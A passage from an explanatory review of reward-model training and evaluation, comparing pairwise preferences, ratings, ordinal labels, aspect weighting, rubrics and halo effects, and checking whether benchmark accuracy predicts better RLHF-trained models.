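The last two rows use the strength of the preference, m, in different ways. Scaling multiplies the ordinary loss by m. The margin version instead subtracts m from the gap between the two scores:

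loss = −log logistic(r_A − r_B − m)

Suppose annotators rated A much better than B, so m = 3, and the model already scores A higher by 2. The ordinary loss is 0.13, the scaled loss is 0.38 and the margin loss is 1.31. The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well over 3, although Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed unit in which "much better" should equal 3. That may be why the margin loss did no better than the ordinary loss, which ignores preference strength, when training began from the base model.

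The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the base differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. A score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength. The two formats weren't perfectly matched, because the pairwise choices yielded only 6,766 training pairs, about two-thirds as many as HelpSteer2 has. If regression used the whole dataset, it had more training examples.

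Using both formats gave the highest score, 93.7, which suggests that the choices contain information that the ratings lack. Extrapolating the model's weights further in the direction that training had moved them raised the score to 94.1. The researchers tried nearly 30 step sizes, so if they chose among them by RewardBench score, part of the 0.4-point gain is luck.

A model that read both responses together and chose the better one scored only 90.0, and 88.1 when it was also trained to write out the annotators' reasons. Direct comparison therefore doesn't give every model the advantage it gave Landesberg's judge.

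### When ratings and choices contradict each other

HelpSteer2's annotators rated responses and chose between them in one sitting, so they could make their choice fit the ratings they had just entered. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and choices separately. People and GPT-3.5 rated responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs of them, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison.

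| Ratings and choices | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that people's ratings and pairwise choices agreed 40.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals. Most disagreements involved a tie in only one format, but where both formats gave a winner, the winners differed in about a third of pairs.

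The difference in format may not explain this disagreement, though. The researchers also compared a fourth annotator's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, people's ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the format seems to have caused no more disagreement than changing the annotator, although the comparison is rough because a majority is more consistent than one person. A better test would have the same people repeat each format, so that a developer could subtract their ordinary inconsistency from the disagreement between formats.

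The explanations for the contradictions are also inconsistent. In one example, annotators chose a response for its density and found the other dull, but the dense response scored lower in the ratings. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with dense responses doing better in ratings and accurate responses doing better in pairwise choices.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format changes which model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The figures are gains in win rate over a random pick:

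| Reward model trained on | People judging by choice | People judging by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Choices | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on the same format. The table supports this only for pairwise choices. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ratings-trained model's lead of 0.7 under ratings is negligible. The choice-trained model might be better overall, with ratings too coarse to show it. Either way, a developer who reported only one column would give a different account of which reward model to use, depending on the column.

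### What a choice leaves out

A pairwise label doesn't show how far apart two responses are or whether both are poor. A pair with helpfulness ratings of 4 and 3 can get the same label as a pair with 1 and 0. HelpSteer2 includes a "neither is valid" option, but it covers only the worst cases, and HelpSteer2 excludes those judgements. Ties are usually dropped too, because the basic Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner.

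Developers sometimes record how strongly annotators prefer one response and then throw that information away. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 recorded four strengths of preference, but Meta merged the top two and discarded pairs with the others.

Liu and colleagues proposed a simple way to use such labels. Give each label a number z from 0 to 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and minimise

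loss = −z log P(A preferred) − (1 − z) log P(B preferred)

A tie pulls the two scores towards being equal, and a label of 0.75 pulls them towards a gap of 1.10, where the model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. When all labels are 0 or 1, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The theory assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 80%. Binary labels must then be 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in 20%, which gives a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed, annotators could give 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06. Because the loss is linear in the label z, both kinds of label have the same expected loss for any reward model, so finer labels reduce noise without changing what the model should learn. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels lower Rademacher complexity, a measure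 of how easily a family of models can fit random noise, which gives a tighter bound on error on new data.

But annotators may not use the labels to estimate what share of people prefer a response. If everyone finds A slightly better, they all give 0.75, even though 100% of them prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators would then be predicting a vote instead of reporting how strongly they feel, and if they all misjudge the vote in the same direction, the average will still be biased.

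The experiments didn't test this, because a 27-billion-parameter reward model generated the labels in a way that satisfied the assumption. Two small models trained on them had these accuracies on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

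Most of the gain came from adding a middle label. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the decisive pairs with ties left RewardBench accuracy unchanged for Llama and raised it from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma. Larger shares gave irregular results, and training only on ties failed because a model can fit them by giving every response the same score. A developer who has already paid for tied pairs would add them to the decisive pairs, which should be more useful than replacing decisive pairs with ties.

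An older method, the Rao–Kupper model, predicts ties explicitly:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λe^(r_B))

When λ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When λ is 2 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated, because developers must choose λ and because a reward model only has to score responses, not predict how often annotators will declare a tie.

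### Keeping only pairs with a large gap

The opposite approach is to discard close pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained an initial reward model on all the pairs in a dataset, ranked the pairs by the absolute gap between the scores it gave the two responses, and trained a new model on the pairs with the largest gaps. The gap is the initial model's estimate, not a human rating. Because the gap is absolute, a pair stays in the data even if the initial model scores the response the annotator rejected much higher than the one they chose.

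Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If a share p of people would prefer the chosen response, the ideal loss gives it a weight of p and the other response a weight of 1 − p, but the usual loss gives them 1 and 0. With a score gap of Δ, the squared difference between the two losses is

error = (1 − p)² × Δ²

Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and get

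average error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × mean of Δ²

The bracket shrinks when p is high and consistent, which is why the paper advises keeping pairs with large, similar gaps. But the factors can be averaged separately only if they are independent, and they aren't, because the paper defines p as logistic(Δ). When that definition is substituted, the error is zero at a gap of 0, peaks at about 0.08 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 3. By this measure the closest pairs add little or no error, so the theory doesn't justify removing them.

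A simpler justification is that annotators often get close pairs wrong. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label on less than half of the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on 83% of the fifth with the largest. They then used the reward models to train chat systems, and GPT-4 compared the systems' answers with the preferred responses in the test data:

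| Starting model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best large-gap subset | Share kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The gains are large, but the table reports the best of several subset sizes for each model, and GPT-4 was the evaluator. GPT-4 disagreed with human annotators most often on the discarded pairs, so the filter may have moved the training data closer to GPT-4's judgments. The reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels hardly changed. Their "calibrated accuracy" improved, but it is the average probability a model gives to the preferred responses, so it rises when the model becomes more confident.

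Lin and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs made the chat systems worse, perhaps because the remaining pairs reflected a simplified preference. A reward model trained without close pairs is unlikely to learn what makes one good answer better than another.

### Forced winners and surface features

Comparison can also draw attention to differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that followed every formatting instruction in a prompt and rewrote each one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without breaking any instructions. Four open models then judged only how well the responses followed the instructions. When the models scored each response separately, the original and the rewrite tied in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the two directly, they called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although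 ties were allowed.

Both responses in this test were perfect by the stated criterion, so ties were correct, and even a crude scorer could give both the top mark. In Landesberg's test, most ties hid real differences. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will therefore do well on this test and badly on Landesberg's.

In another test, the researchers took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had liked less, keeping its facts and mistakes. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. Some switches would probably happen after any rewording, and a neutral rewrite would have shown how many.

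The best evidence for scoring comes from a third test, in which one response was worse because it broke one or more instructions. Before any change of tone, the judges usually identified the better response in both formats. When the researchers made the worse response sound assertive, accuracy dropped sharply in direct comparisons, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but stayed about the same with separate scores. A failure to notice differences therefore doesn't fully explain why the scores were stable. The judges were small or older models, and Tripathi and colleagues tested only instruction-following this way, so stronger judges or other criteria might give different results.

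Comparisons by LLM judges can also form cycles, in which A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C. Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples for an 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce a cycle, so it must disagree with the judge on at least one of the comparisons.

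In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under instructions to produce three levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers chose between documents, and for others they scored each document against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria. Their choices favoured the document written to the higher quality level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

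Better documents tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part of the advantage, the choices' accuracy would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' accuracy before any adjustment for length. Length isn't necessarily a bias here, since a careful legal analysis may need more words. Yang and colleagues compared choices with rubrics, so their result doesn't show that choices work better than a single overall rating.

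Other annotators' choices show less distortion. HelpSteer2's annotators chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, but the second response also got the higher helpfulness rating 5.4 percentage points more often. Comparing the responses doesn't seem to have increased the preference for the second response.

### Agreement when people see both responses

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated two things that pairwise labels usually combine: seeing both responses and giving only a verdict. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or just chose the better of the two. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha for which translation was better:

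| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Choosing without marking errors barely improved agreement. Marking errors side by side worked best, partly because the translators became more consistent about marking errors that both translations shared. That consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% for English–German. Song and colleagues suspect that people who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style and may be swayed by length. The systems they paired were all close in quality, so the low agreement in every column is unsurprising.

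*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small study, found a clearer advantage for choices. Its eight participants agreed more often when they compared captions directly than when the researchers inferred comparisons from their ratings. The inferred comparisons left out any pair that a participant had rated equally, which should have helped the ratings by removing many of the closest cases.

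### Choosing a format

Ratings are safer than pairwise choices for filtering a large pool of responses, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix a common scale across prompts. Wang and colleagues' highest-scoring Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards ranging from −33.5 to 2.7.

Pairwise choices that record how strong each preference is are at least as good as ratings for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, where responses to the same prompt are compared with each other. Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, though these outperform regression models only when training starts from a model already trained on ratings.

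Whether pairwise choices save time depends on the number of responses. Three legal documents need three comparisons or three rubric scores, and the lawyers took less than half as long to choose as to score. With ten documents, comparing every pair would take about 86 minutes at the median speed, while scoring all ten with the rubric would take 47. A developer could compare only some of the pairs, but each document's position in the ranking would then be less certain.

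To judge whether a response is true or follows instructions, a judge should score or check each response separately, because a confident tone is most likely to mislead it in a direct comparison. For general quality, a developer collecting new labels can get most of the benefits of both formats by showing people two responses side by side, asking them to rate each one, and then asking which is better and by how much. The choice takes only a few more seconds once an annotator has read both responses. The form should include a tie option, which HelpSteer2's form lacks.

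## Scoring by aspect and by rubric

An overall rating and a pairwise choice both leave out the reasons for the verdict. Suppose a user asks what to do about a pan of oil that has caught fire. One chatbot replies, "Turn off the heat and cover the pan." Another writes a calm, well-organised answer that also starts with turning off the heat, but then recommends pouring water on the oil, which spreads the fire. Annotators who rate correctness and style from 0 to 4 might give the curt answer 4 for correctness and 1 for style, and the fluent answer 1 for correctness and 4 for style, so that both total 5.

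A reward model trained on the totals would learn that the answers are equally good. The separate ratings show that one needs friendlier wording and the other is dangerous. They also let a developer change the balance between correctness and style later without hiring annotators again. But a developer who has to pick one answer still needs a way to turn the ratings back into a decision:

| Rule | How it compares responses | Who sets the priorities |
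|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Highest Σ wₖxₖ | The developer, or a formula the developer picks |
| Prompt-dependent weights | Highest Σ gₖ(prompt) xₖ | A network trained on preferences |
| Target profile | Lowest √Σ(xₖ − tₖ)² | The user |
| Strict order | Higher rating on the first aspect that differs | The developer |
| Rubric points | Highest Σ wⱼGⱼ / Σ wⱼ | Whoever writes the rubric |

Here xₖ is the rating on aspect k, wₖ and gₖ are weights, and tₖ is the rating the user wants. Gⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j of the rubric and 0 if it doesn't.

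### Fixed weights for safety rules

The two answers about the fire score the same with equal weights, and any extra weight on correctness makes the curt one win. *HelpSteer2* chose its weights by how well they worked on a benchmark. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) aims to avoid this because choosing weights that way risks leaking the test into the model.

They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender. People had already chosen the better response in each pair, so the researchers could measure how often each rule's ratings favoured the same one. They also computed the entropy of each rule's ratings:

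H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of ratings at each level. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93, so Li and colleagues gave high-entropy rules less weight:

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / Σ e^(−Hⱼ/2)

If one rule's entropy is higher than another's by 1, it gets 61% of the other's weight. These are the accuracies on RewardBench's safety tasks for two versions of the reward model, each built on a different language model with 8 billion parameters:

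| Weights | Llama 3.1 version | Llama 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Learned, prompt-dependent | 86.0% | – |
| Entropy-based | 88.5% | 83.1% |

The safety tasks contain 740 pairs, so the three-point lead over equal weights in the first column is about 22 pairs. About 17 of those come from one of the five tasks. In the second column, the scores on the separate tasks average 76.7% for equal weights and 87.3% for entropy-based ones, which doesn't match the published totals and would make the lead larger.

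The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Li and colleagues prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule that rates good responses no higher than bad ones. They call such a rule maximally entropic, but a rule with high entropy can still be informative. A rule that gave every preferred response the top mark and every rejected one the bottom mark would always be right, and it would also have the highest entropy possible with two marks.

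A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so it gets the largest weight even though it has no effect on the ranking. In HelpSteer2, where coherence ratings cluster near the top of the scale, the formula would probably give coherence more weight than correctness. Developers should therefore check that entropy predicts accuracy for the aspects they are scoring before they use the formula.

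### Weights that depend on the prompt or the user

Correctness matters more in advice about a fire than in a birthday poem. ArmoRM, the reward model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), therefore weights its scores according to the prompt. It predicts scores for 19 aspects, and a small gating network reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights, summing to one, for combining them. Suppose only two aspects counted, and a curt answer scored 4 for correctness and 1 for style while a fluent one scored 1 and 4. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style, the curt answer would win by 3.4 to 1.6. With the weights swapped, the fluent one would win by the same margin.

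The developers first fitted the 19 scores by linear regression on top of a frozen language model, and then trained the gating network on preference pairs. The weights therefore reflect whatever people preferred in those pairs, and nobody sets them directly. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, but that total doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed. Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison, in which their version of a gating network beat equal weights by half a point, or about four pairs out of 740.

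Because the weights change from prompt to prompt, correctness has no single weight in the model's scores. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining the internals of reward models, warns that any single direction used to summarise ArmoRM's weighting would be misleading. Changing weights can also make scores harder to compare across prompts. If the network shifts weight to an aspect on which nearly all responses do well, every score for that prompt goes up, and a filter that pools many prompts will keep more responses to that prompt.

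The user can set the priorities instead. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model score responses on HelpSteer2's five aspects, then picked the response whose scores were closest to those the user had specified. A user could ask for high correctness and medium verbosity, which a weighted sum can't express because more of an aspect always raises the total or always lowers it. But the rule also penalises a response for exceeding the target. If a user asks for a correctness of 3 out of 4, a 4 is penalised as much as a 2.

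### A strict order of priorities

Under a strict order, style counts only if two responses are equally correct, so it can't make up for a wrong answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used this kind of rule in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* to create preference data from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four language models ten passages for each question, and in half of the cases the passage with the answer was missing.

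An LLM judge then labelled each response on four aspects, in this order of priority: whether it attempted an answer or abstained, whether the passages supported it (faithfulness), whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. When the passages contained the answer, an attempt beat an abstention, and the other three aspects decided between two attempts. When the passages didn't contain the answer, an abstention beat an attempt, and the other aspects were ignored. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner.

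Three more LLM judges labelled the same 2,400 responses:

| Aspect | Agreement between judges | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer behaviour | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 | 957 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 | 169 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 | 56 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 | 38 |

Fleiss' kappa, like the kappas reported for HelpSteer2, corrects for chance agreement. It is low for faithfulness because the judges rated 86% of attempted answers as fully supported, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

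When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The winners can be much more stable than the labels because answer behaviour decides 78% of the pairs, and the judges almost never disagree about it. A changed label also affects the winner only if it changes which response is ahead. If a stricter judge marks both responses down from "fully supported" to "partially supported", they still tie on faithfulness, and correctness decides between them as before.

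The 91.7% is an average over kinds of pairs with very different rates, though. Of the 957 pairs decided by answer behaviour, 955 (99.8%) kept their winner. Since 1,119 pairs kept their winner in total, only 164 of the other 263 (62%) did. Most of the rest presumably became ties. Faithfulness decides only 12 of the 156 pairs in the benchmark's test set, and correctness only four, so a reward model could score well on it with little ability to recognise an unfaithful or incorrect answer.

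The order of priorities also means that when the passages contain the answer, any attempt beats an abstention, even an attempt that the passages contradict. About a fifth of the attempted answers had at least one fault. Yet Franzone and colleagues themselves argue that in law it is often better to refuse than to give a confident answer without support. Ranking unsupported attempts below abstentions would fix this. Franzone and colleagues also note that agreement among LLM judges can't replace a check by lawyers, which the benchmark hasn't had.

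### Rubrics as tests

Developers can write a separate rubric for each prompt. For the burning pan, the criteria might be that the response says to turn off the heat, says to cover the pan and warns against using water. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is usually the share of the available points that the response earns.

Two responses that meet different criteria can therefore earn the same score. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, separate them with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each question in an exam as evidence about a student's ability, and takes into account that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. Applied to a rubric, it gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

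P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination is how steeply the chance rises around that point. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps updating it as new verdicts come in.

The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, which is the one that maximises

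Σ [Gⱼ log Pⱼ + (1 − Gⱼ) log(1 − Pⱼ)] − z² / (2σ²)

The last term pulls the estimate towards average quality, which matters most when there are few criteria. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal points, difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and discriminations of 1, and that σ is 1:

| Easy criterion | Medium criterion | Hard criterion | Rubric points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.67 | 0.34 |
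| Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Failing the easy criterion lowers the score the most, because a good response would rarely fail it. If the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model replaced Φ, difficulty would no longer affect the order. The ranking would match that of a sum of the criteria weighted by their discrimination.

In one test of how stable the rewards are, Yazdani and colleagues collected three independent verdicts on every criterion. The share of response pairs that stayed in the same order without tying was 5.4 percentage points higher with their method than with rubric points. Part of this gain comes from having fewer ties. The verdicts matched the consensus almost 99% of the time, so even an arbitrary tie-breaker based on which criteria a response met would have done well on this measure.

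Splitting each rubric at random into two halves is a better test, since an arbitrary tie-breaker wouldn't make the halves agree. On one science dataset, the rank correlation between the two halves' orderings was 15.1 points higher than with rubric points, but on the other three datasets the gain was only 0.5 to 3.6 points.

The researchers also corrupted some of the verdicts and measured how similar the resulting rewards were to those from clean scores. When the errors affected only some criteria, their method's rewards were 1.3 to 5.1 points more similar than those from the plain share of criteria met. The plain share did better by 0.8 to 1.2 points when errors fell evenly on all criteria or when the judge was lenient across the whole rubric towards responses of a certain length.

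In training, it raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points for one small language model and made almost no difference for two others, with one run in each condition. It also reduced the amount of judging needed, because the estimated difficulties and discriminations could be used to pick the most informative half of the criteria. Trained on that half, the first model ended up within 0.1 points of one trained with rubric points on the full rubric.

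The most serious objection concerns what the weights measure. Yazdani and colleagues distinguish how much a criterion should count, which rubric points express, from how much its verdict reveals about the response's overall quality, which their method estimates. These can differ greatly. If responses that warn against water are otherwise no better than those that don't, the warning reveals little about overall quality and will barely affect the reward, even though the user's safety may depend on it.

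The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, so it can't represent an answer that is good in one way and bad in another. The researchers suggest estimating several qualities when a rubric has explicit trade-offs, but combining those estimates would again require a rule.

### Halo effects

Separate labels are useful only if annotators judge the aspects separately. A halo effect can prevent this. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked extra factual mistakes in responses that were merely off topic. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), people read conversations with a film recommender, and their ratings of its competence, the interaction and the outcome all reflected a single impression of quality.

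LLM judges show a similar pattern. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis to GPT-4o's judgements. This method looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many ratings. The ratings for correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would mean that the factor explained the rating entirely.

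High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because responses that are good in one way are often good in others. To account for this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fitted a statistical model of essay quality and checked whether the errors left over in a judge's five sub-scores still correlated. The errors did correlate for LLM judges that gave all the scores at once. Scoring each aspect in a separate call halved the effect.

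Trained human raters may show as strong a halo effect as LLM judges. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the effect was at least as strong in LLM judges, but a follow-up check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible evidence that the LLM judges' effect was stronger. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has LLM judges consider one criterion at a time because of the halo effect. The drawback is that a rubric with ten criteria then needs ten calls for each response.

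In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written literature surveys, experts compared pairs of surveys on their outlines, content and references. The winner on outline also won on content 69.4% of the time, and the winner on content also won on references only 55.6% of the time. These figures could mean that people can judge aspects separately, or they could reflect noise. Two independent verdicts on the same quality, each right 75% of the time, would match only 62.5% of the time.

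### Whether correlated aspects add information

If two aspects nearly always rise and fall together, the second may not be worth scoring. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) tested this on customer-service transcripts that a language model had rated overall and on several components. Adding the component ratings to the model's overall rating didn't improve predictions of the customer's rating, but it did help explain why a rating was high or low, which a developer needs to know to fix anything.

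Such explanations require much more precise ratings than an overall score does. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people's ratings of a voice assistant's response quality and task completion correlated at 0.793. If each rating had a reliability of 0.85, the difference between them would have a reliability of only 0.28, by the formula given earlier. A developer could trust either rating, but not a claim that a particular response was stronger on one than on the other. Averaging over many responses from the same system would make the comparison more reliable.

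Still, highly correlated ratings can disagree on individual responses. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943 in HelpSteer2. If both followed a bell curve, about 11% of responses would be above average on one and below average on the other. Some of those would reflect rating errors or tiny differences, but the real exceptions would include fluent, wrong answers. A developer trying to catch these needs the separate correctness rating, even if it barely improves predictions for the typical response.

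### Choosing the rule

Even perfect aspect ratings wouldn't settle which answer is better. They record how correct and how well written each answer is, but not how much correctness people would give up for better writing. Developers can estimate that trade-off from people's overall choices, as ArmoRM's did, but any fault in those choices will then affect the weights given to each aspect. Otherwise, somebody has to set the weights as a matter of policy, and should disclose that they did.

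A developer can also combine rules, for instance by rejecting every answer with a correctness rating below 3 and ranking the rest by a weighted sum. This removes the advice to pour water on burning oil, whatever the weights, and two sound answers can still be ranked by style. The developer must judge how much error is tolerable when setting the threshold, and some dangerous answers could still pass if a halo effect inflates the correctness ratings of well-written answers.

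The choice of rule matters only for some pairs. If one response is at least as good as another on every aspect and better on at least one, a strict order and any weighted sum with positive weights will both rank it higher. Yazdani and colleagues prove that their reward has the same property for rubric criteria. Before debating weights, a developer can therefore count the pairs in which each response is better on a different aspect. If those make up 3% of a dataset, almost any reasonable rule will produce nearly the same labels, but if they make up 40%, the rule can change much of what the reward model learns.

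## Whether agreement with labels predicts a better trained model

A reward model's accuracy has predictive validity if more accurate reward models produce better language models when used in training. Researchers can test this by training copies of one language model, each against a different reward model, and comparing the results. Few have done so, because every reward model needs its own training run and someone has to judge the resulting language models.

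### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran this test with real users as the judges. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has human preference labels and correctness labels. The human labels are 16,038 pairwise votes by Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 chat models. The correctness labels come from programs that check 32 responses from one model to each question in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

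The researchers then had nine reward models each score 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair, and a response drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produced nine new versions of Llama, which users compared on Chatbot Arena over six days.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the users' ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chat models and compared that ranking with the users' own. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the users' ratings. They suggest that a ranking of whole systems is too coarse a measure. It also matches the task poorly, since each reward model only had to choose among responses from a single Llama model.

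Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and the narrow range of scores could have pushed the correlation towards zero, but it doesn't readily explain a negative one. Developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later suspected this because scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

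With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. More votes would hardly narrow it, because the ratings of the trained models ranged from 1172 to 1216 with margins of about 10 points either way, which already implies a reliability of about 0.9. Estimating a correlation of 0.77 to within 0.1 would take nearly 70 reward models. The 0.77 is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers singled it out after comparing many metrics on many subsets of the data.

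A single reward model can greatly change the result. The correlation between average accuracy on the correctness labels and users' ratings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.60. It falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which ranked first on both.

The human labels had another advantage, since Chatbot Arena users supplied both the labels and the final ratings. If those users like long, neatly formatted answers, a reward model that favors such answers will look accurate and will also produce a popular chat model. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with the human labels fell slightly and those with the correctness labels didn't change. A shared preference for style therefore seems to explain only a little of the 0.77 correlation. But the experiment measures popularity with one group of users, and a chat model can become more popular without becoming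 more accurate.

### Seventeen reward models in two uses

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues avoided preference votes and built most of the test from responses that are right or wrong. A program checks whether responses follow instructions such as ending every sentence with an emoji. For mathematics, the researchers took the most common answer among several models and checked every example by hand. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on the label. These labels don't average over people's tastes, but the factual ones will contain any mistake that both models make.

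The researchers tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-n selection by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses across seven sets of tasks. The researchers had also tried stronger language models, but so many of those models' 16 responses were correct that the choice mattered little. The 0.87 correlation therefore comes from a setting where both the responses and the reward models varied a lot.

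They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column gives the trained model's average score on nine sets of tasks, where the untrained model scored 54.1:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
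| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

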